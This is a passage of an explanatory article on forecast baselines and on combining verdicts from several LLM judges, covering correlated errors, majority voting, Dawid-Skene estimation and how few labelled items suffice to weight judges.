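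The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Systems that outside teams built to do research did somewhat better than the standard models, but Vaticinus Research considers this evidence fragile. The finding does fit the AIA result, because a model can improve on the market price only by finding something that traders missed.

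### What makes a naive forecast strong?

How hard a naive forecast is to beat often depends mainly on the age of its information. Ten more days of trading reduced the market's Brier score by 9%. Weekly persistence, which repeats last week's demand, works well if the weather and the calendar resemble last week's, but fails when a cold spell begins. A fair comparison uses a naive forecast based on the newest value available to the forecaster. A model beats that forecast most easily when something relevant has changed since the value was recorded.

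Chance also limits what any model can gain. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 3% chance and the market price is 3%, the market's expected Brier score is 0.029. Nobody can improve on that without learning something new about the event. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a sports model that used the teams' records beat one that used only home advantage by 0.8 percentage points. The prediction market added another 0.4 points. Leagues try to keep games unpredictable, so a small improvement may be most of what is possible.

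A small advantage is also hard to detect. The interval around the superforecasters' result implies that the difference between their squared error and the market's had a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. With 57 questions, their advantage of 0.017 was about two standard errors. An advantage of 0.005 would need nearly 700 independent questions to be that many standard errors. Someone forecasting elections or wars may never have enough outcomes to show that a model beats the market.

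## Can the verdicts of several AI evaluators be combined in the same way?

Verdicts can be combined with the same arithmetic as forecasts, but in most tests a majority vote of AI evaluators was no more accurate than the best evaluator alone. Evaluators make many of the same mistakes, and without known outcomes it is hard to learn which of them should get more weight.

Researchers usually call these evaluators judges. Besides grading answers, a judge may rate a summary from 1 to 5 or estimate how likely a system is to fail. Checking its verdicts usually requires paying an expert or waiting for a failure that may not happen for months, if at all.

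### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the three judges always give the same verdict, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each judge alone.

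A majority vote can also be less accurate than each judge alone. Suppose that on 30% of the questions exactly two of the three judges are wrong, with each pair equally likely, and that on the rest all three are right. Each judge is right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70%.

| How the three judges' errors coincide | Error correlation | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 89.6% |
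| Same verdict on 37.5% of questions, independent on the rest | 0.375 | 86.0% |
| Errors always come in pairs | 0.375 | 70.0% |
| Always the same verdict | 1 | 80.0% |

The two middle rows have the same error correlation and so the same effective number of judges, 1.7. The effective number determines how much averaging improves load forecasts, but for votes it is only a warning sign, because the result also depends on how often a majority of the judges are wrong on the same case.

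### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

Language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

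Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges from seven companies on four tests of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the better explanation of a story, and in RewardBench the better of two answers. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, had seven models answer 555 four-option questions and took the most common answer to each. The voting works in the same way, although these models were answering questions rather than grading answers.

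| Test | Models | Error correlation | Effective number | Best single model | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 0.35 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 0.33 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Nee and colleagues | 7 | 0.285 | 2.58 | 95.3% | 88.6% |

Identifying the best model requires labelled answers, so someone without them could not simply have used it. But the gap in Nee and colleagues' results is far too large to be due to chance. Their models' accuracies ranged from 63% to 95%, and the weaker models could outvote the strongest one.

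Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on MNLI. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Some of these shared "errors" may be differences of opinion, because Kohli took the most common label from 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Differences of opinion cannot explain all of them, though, because on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

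More accurate models do not solve the problem of correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 400 RewardBench pairs, these three were right 92% of the time on average and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The majority of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, voting lowered accuracy from an average of 71% to 68%.

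Hossain and colleagues then added three Gemini models and five of the small open models to the three leading ones. The effective number rose from 1.4 to 3.8 on RewardBench, but the majority's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. The new judges made different errors, but also more of them.

Shared errors also make a comparison between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges that each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but on only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of the samples they drew, a test that treated every vote as independent showed a significant difference between the systems, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

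*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Two possible reasons are that the judges shared training data and that the human raters followed conventions nobody had written down for the judges, but the study could not separate these effects.

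### Judges that favour similar models

A judge without an answer key tends to mark an answer correct if it would have given the same one. Suppose a judge would get 80% of the questions right and the model it grades gets 60%. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge marks another 9% of the questions correct by mistake, and the model scores 64%. If they each chose at random from three wrong options, the mistaken credit would be 5% and the model would score 60%, which happens to be its true accuracy.

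Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the best model from each company to grade the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself got wrong. A panel drawn from several companies reduces the bias towards any one company's models, but it cannot correct for wrong answers so common that every judge accepts them.

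### How much can more judges help?

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a limit on the gain from adding judges. In their model, judge $j$ has a hidden score on each question,

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is the same for every judge and is low when the question is hard, $\xi_j$ is the judge's own luck, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judges' scores. Both $U$ and $\xi_j$ follow the standard normal distribution. The judge is wrong when its score falls below a threshold $\tau = \Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

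With a very large panel, individual luck averages out. More than half the judges are then wrong whenever $\sqrt{\rho}\,U$ is below $\tau$, so the error rate cannot fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

If each judge is right 80% of the time and $\rho = 0.5$, the accuracy of the combined verdict approaches 88.3% (an error rate of 11.7%) as more judges are added. This is slightly less accurate than combining three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time.

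Turkmen and colleagues therefore looked for better ways to choose a small panel. Their method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model whose verdicts provide the most new information about the right answer beyond those of the models already chosen. They measure this using mutual information, which is how much a set of verdicts reduces uncertainty about the answer. Estimating it requires labelled questions. If the models' errors were independent, the method would choose the most accurate models.

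They tested it on 12 models and 8,366 yes-or-no medical items, using 80% of the items to choose the panel and the rest to test it. The best panel of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel chosen by accuracy alone. The best panel mixed models from several companies, whose scores correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same company. The gain over a single model was also small, since GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 17%.

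Large panels did worse. On general-knowledge questions, the error rate was 14.1% with six models and 17.1% with all 13, while GPT-4.1 alone had about 15%. The combination rule looked up how often "yes" had been right for each pattern of votes. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, but there were only 8,000 items to learn from. Estimating too many weights causes the same problem in a less extreme form.

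### Estimating accuracy without labels

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each judge is when nobody knows the right answers. It works like this:

1. Give every item a provisional answer, such as the majority verdict.
2. For each judge, count how often it gives each verdict when the provisional answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each answer for every item.
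4. Count again, this time treating an item with a 70% chance of yes as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the right answer is $c$ is proportional to

$$\pi_c \prod_i P_i(v_i \mid c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is how common that answer is overall, $v_i$ is judge $i$'s verdict, and $P_i(v_i \mid c)$ is how often that judge gives this verdict when $c$ is right. Suppose yes and no are equally common and the judges' estimated accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%. If the first says yes and the others say no, the two products are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for no. Yes has an 80% chance of being right, despite losing the vote.

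It may seem impossible to learn accuracy from verdicts alone, but agreement rates contain the information if errors are independent. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two judges' accuracies and $g_{12}$ the share of yes-or-no items on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

$$2g_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1).$$

With three judges there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so

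$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C 70%. If their errors are independent, A agrees with each of the others on 66% of items, and B agrees with C on 58%. The formula then gives exactly the right accuracies, provided that the judges are better than chance. (If all three were wrong as often as they are now right, the agreement rates would be the same.)

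Now suppose B and C are the same model under two names, so they agree on every item.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Estimate when errors are independent | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Estimate when B and C are copies | 66% | 100% | 100% |

The formula estimates that the copies are perfectly accurate because they agree with each other, and that A is poor because it disagrees with them. A verdict weighted by these estimates would match the copies' verdict every time and be right on 70% of items. More unlabelled items would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness, because multiplying the probabilities in step 3 assumes that judges' errors are independent once the right answer is known.

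Real judges are not exact copies of each other, so the damage is usually smaller. On Kohli's four tests, the method scored 70.7% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, compared with 88.7%. On the other two tests, it scored almost exactly the same as the vote.

#### Newer methods

Ratings on a scale need more data. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method estimates a table of 25 probabilities for each judge, so 300 items provide only 12 ratings per entry on average. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) uses the order of the ratings to describe each judge with five numbers, one for reliability and four for how strictly it uses the scale. On three benchmarks, the resulting scores matched human ratings better than those from the plain mean or Dawid and Skene's method. Ahn also proves that the error from estimating these numbers shrinks in inverse proportion to the number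 of items, whereas the plain mean's disadvantage stays the same. Weighting therefore needs fewer items to outperform the plain mean when the judges differ widely. The proof still assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a paper first released in October 2025, use agreement between models in two ways. One method estimates each model's accuracy $x$ from how often the models agree, much like the formula above, and weights its vote by

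$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers. With two answers, a judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the first outvotes two of the second but not three. These weights are the best possible if the errors are independent and the accuracies are known.

The other method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, subtracts from each answer's votes the number expected if the other models had answered differently. If two perfect models and two that guess split two against two, a majority vote can only break the tie at random, but this method picks the perfect pair's answer because those two always agree. It would also favor a pair of identical mediocre models, since they always agree too.

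| Test | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between two answers | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General-knowledge questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

These results come from four fairly strong models. The estimated weights consistently beat the majority vote, in 47 of 48 comparisons with different sets of models, even though the models' errors are not independent. But when Ai and colleagues added four weaker models from the same families, accuracy with estimated weights fell from 73.7% to 72.4% on preferences and from 90.4% to 88.5% on general knowledge, and someone without labels would have no direct way to notice the drop.

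*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) drops the independence assumption. Its model adds a term for every pair of judges, which measures how much more often the two vote together than their separate voting patterns would explain. With six judges and no labels, the model correctly judged whether a passage answers a question on 90% of items, compared with 82% for a weighted vote and 80% for a plain one. It also beat the weighted vote by 7 points on toxic comments and by 7 points on summaries. The improvements are large, but the method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items, and the main results do not include the best single judge for comparison.

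### What a few labels add

Stacking needs items with known correct answers, but even a small sample of them prevents the worst mistakes. With 100 such items, judge A's estimated accuracy would be near 90% and the copies' near 70%, give or take 3 to 5 points. Weights based on these accuracies would let A outvote both copies, and the panel would be right 90% of the time instead of 70%. These estimates are noisy, but errors the judges share do not bias them.

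A hundred labels are too few to tell judges of similar quality apart. If one judge is right 80% of the time and another 85%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 280 labelled items. Kohli weighted nine judges by their accuracy on labelled items and gained at most 0.2 points over a plain vote, because the judges were about equally good. Weighting load forecasts by accuracy also gained little, for the same reason.

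Weights matter more for the seven models that Nee and colleagues used, because the models' accuracies differed widely. The researchers estimated each model's accuracy in each subject from labelled questions, weighted its vote by the log-odds of that accuracy, and tested the weights on families of questions they had held back. Weighting raised accuracy from the plain vote's 88.6% to 96.2%. A perfect selector would have scored 99.8%, because at least one model had the right answer on that share of the questions, so they report that weighting recovered 68% of the gap between the plain vote and a perfect selector. The best single model scored 95.3%, and weighting recovered only 20% of the gap between that model and a perfect selector, or about five more questions out of 555.

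Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that weak judges should be kept when labels are available. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the weights can reverse its verdicts. On each of four benchmarks, with half the items labelled, keeping all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. However, a reported loss of 0.016 on one benchmark corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%, which is so good that the result needs independent checking.

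Hossain and colleagues used 100 labels per dataset to choose either a simple majority vote or one of three more elaborate methods that rank verdicts by reliability. Their selector chose the majority vote on each of eight fact-checking datasets.

Estimating a failure rate takes more labels than choosing between judges does. Suppose a system fails on 2% of tasks, and a panel flags 90% of the failures but also 10% of the successes. The panel flags 11.6% of all tasks, almost six times the true failure rate. If we know both of the panel's error rates, we can correct this: (11.6 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 2%. But a false-alarm rate measured on 100 successful tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points. This gives the corrected estimate a standard error of almost 4 points, which is larger than the failure rate.

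### What disagreement and agreement reveal

If two judges disagree on 30% of yes-or-no items, one of them is wrong each time. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 30%, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. This limit can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, and it holds however closely the judges' errors are related. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning by finding every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers. Perfect agreement sets no such limit, because two judges who always agree could be always right or always wrong.

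Disagreement also shows where to look for errors. In Kohli's MNLI test, the majority was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed and on 36.9% of the other 681. A person who checked every disputed item would find about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have to check two-thirds of the test.

A unanimous verdict is stronger evidence when the judges make their errors independently. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time and yes and no are equally likely, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. If the judges all learned the same misconception from the same training data, they would agree whether they were right or wrong, and their unanimous verdict would be no more reliable than one judge's.

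Judges' verdicts need to be checked for accuracy even when their votes are only weakly correlated. Hossain and colleagues created items on which judges with the same bias supported the wrong answer. When these items made up 20% of the test, the correlation between votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent. Yet the verdicts that at least three-quarters of them supported were right only 79% of the time. Anyone with a limited budget for labels should therefore spend some of it on a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes that every judge makes.
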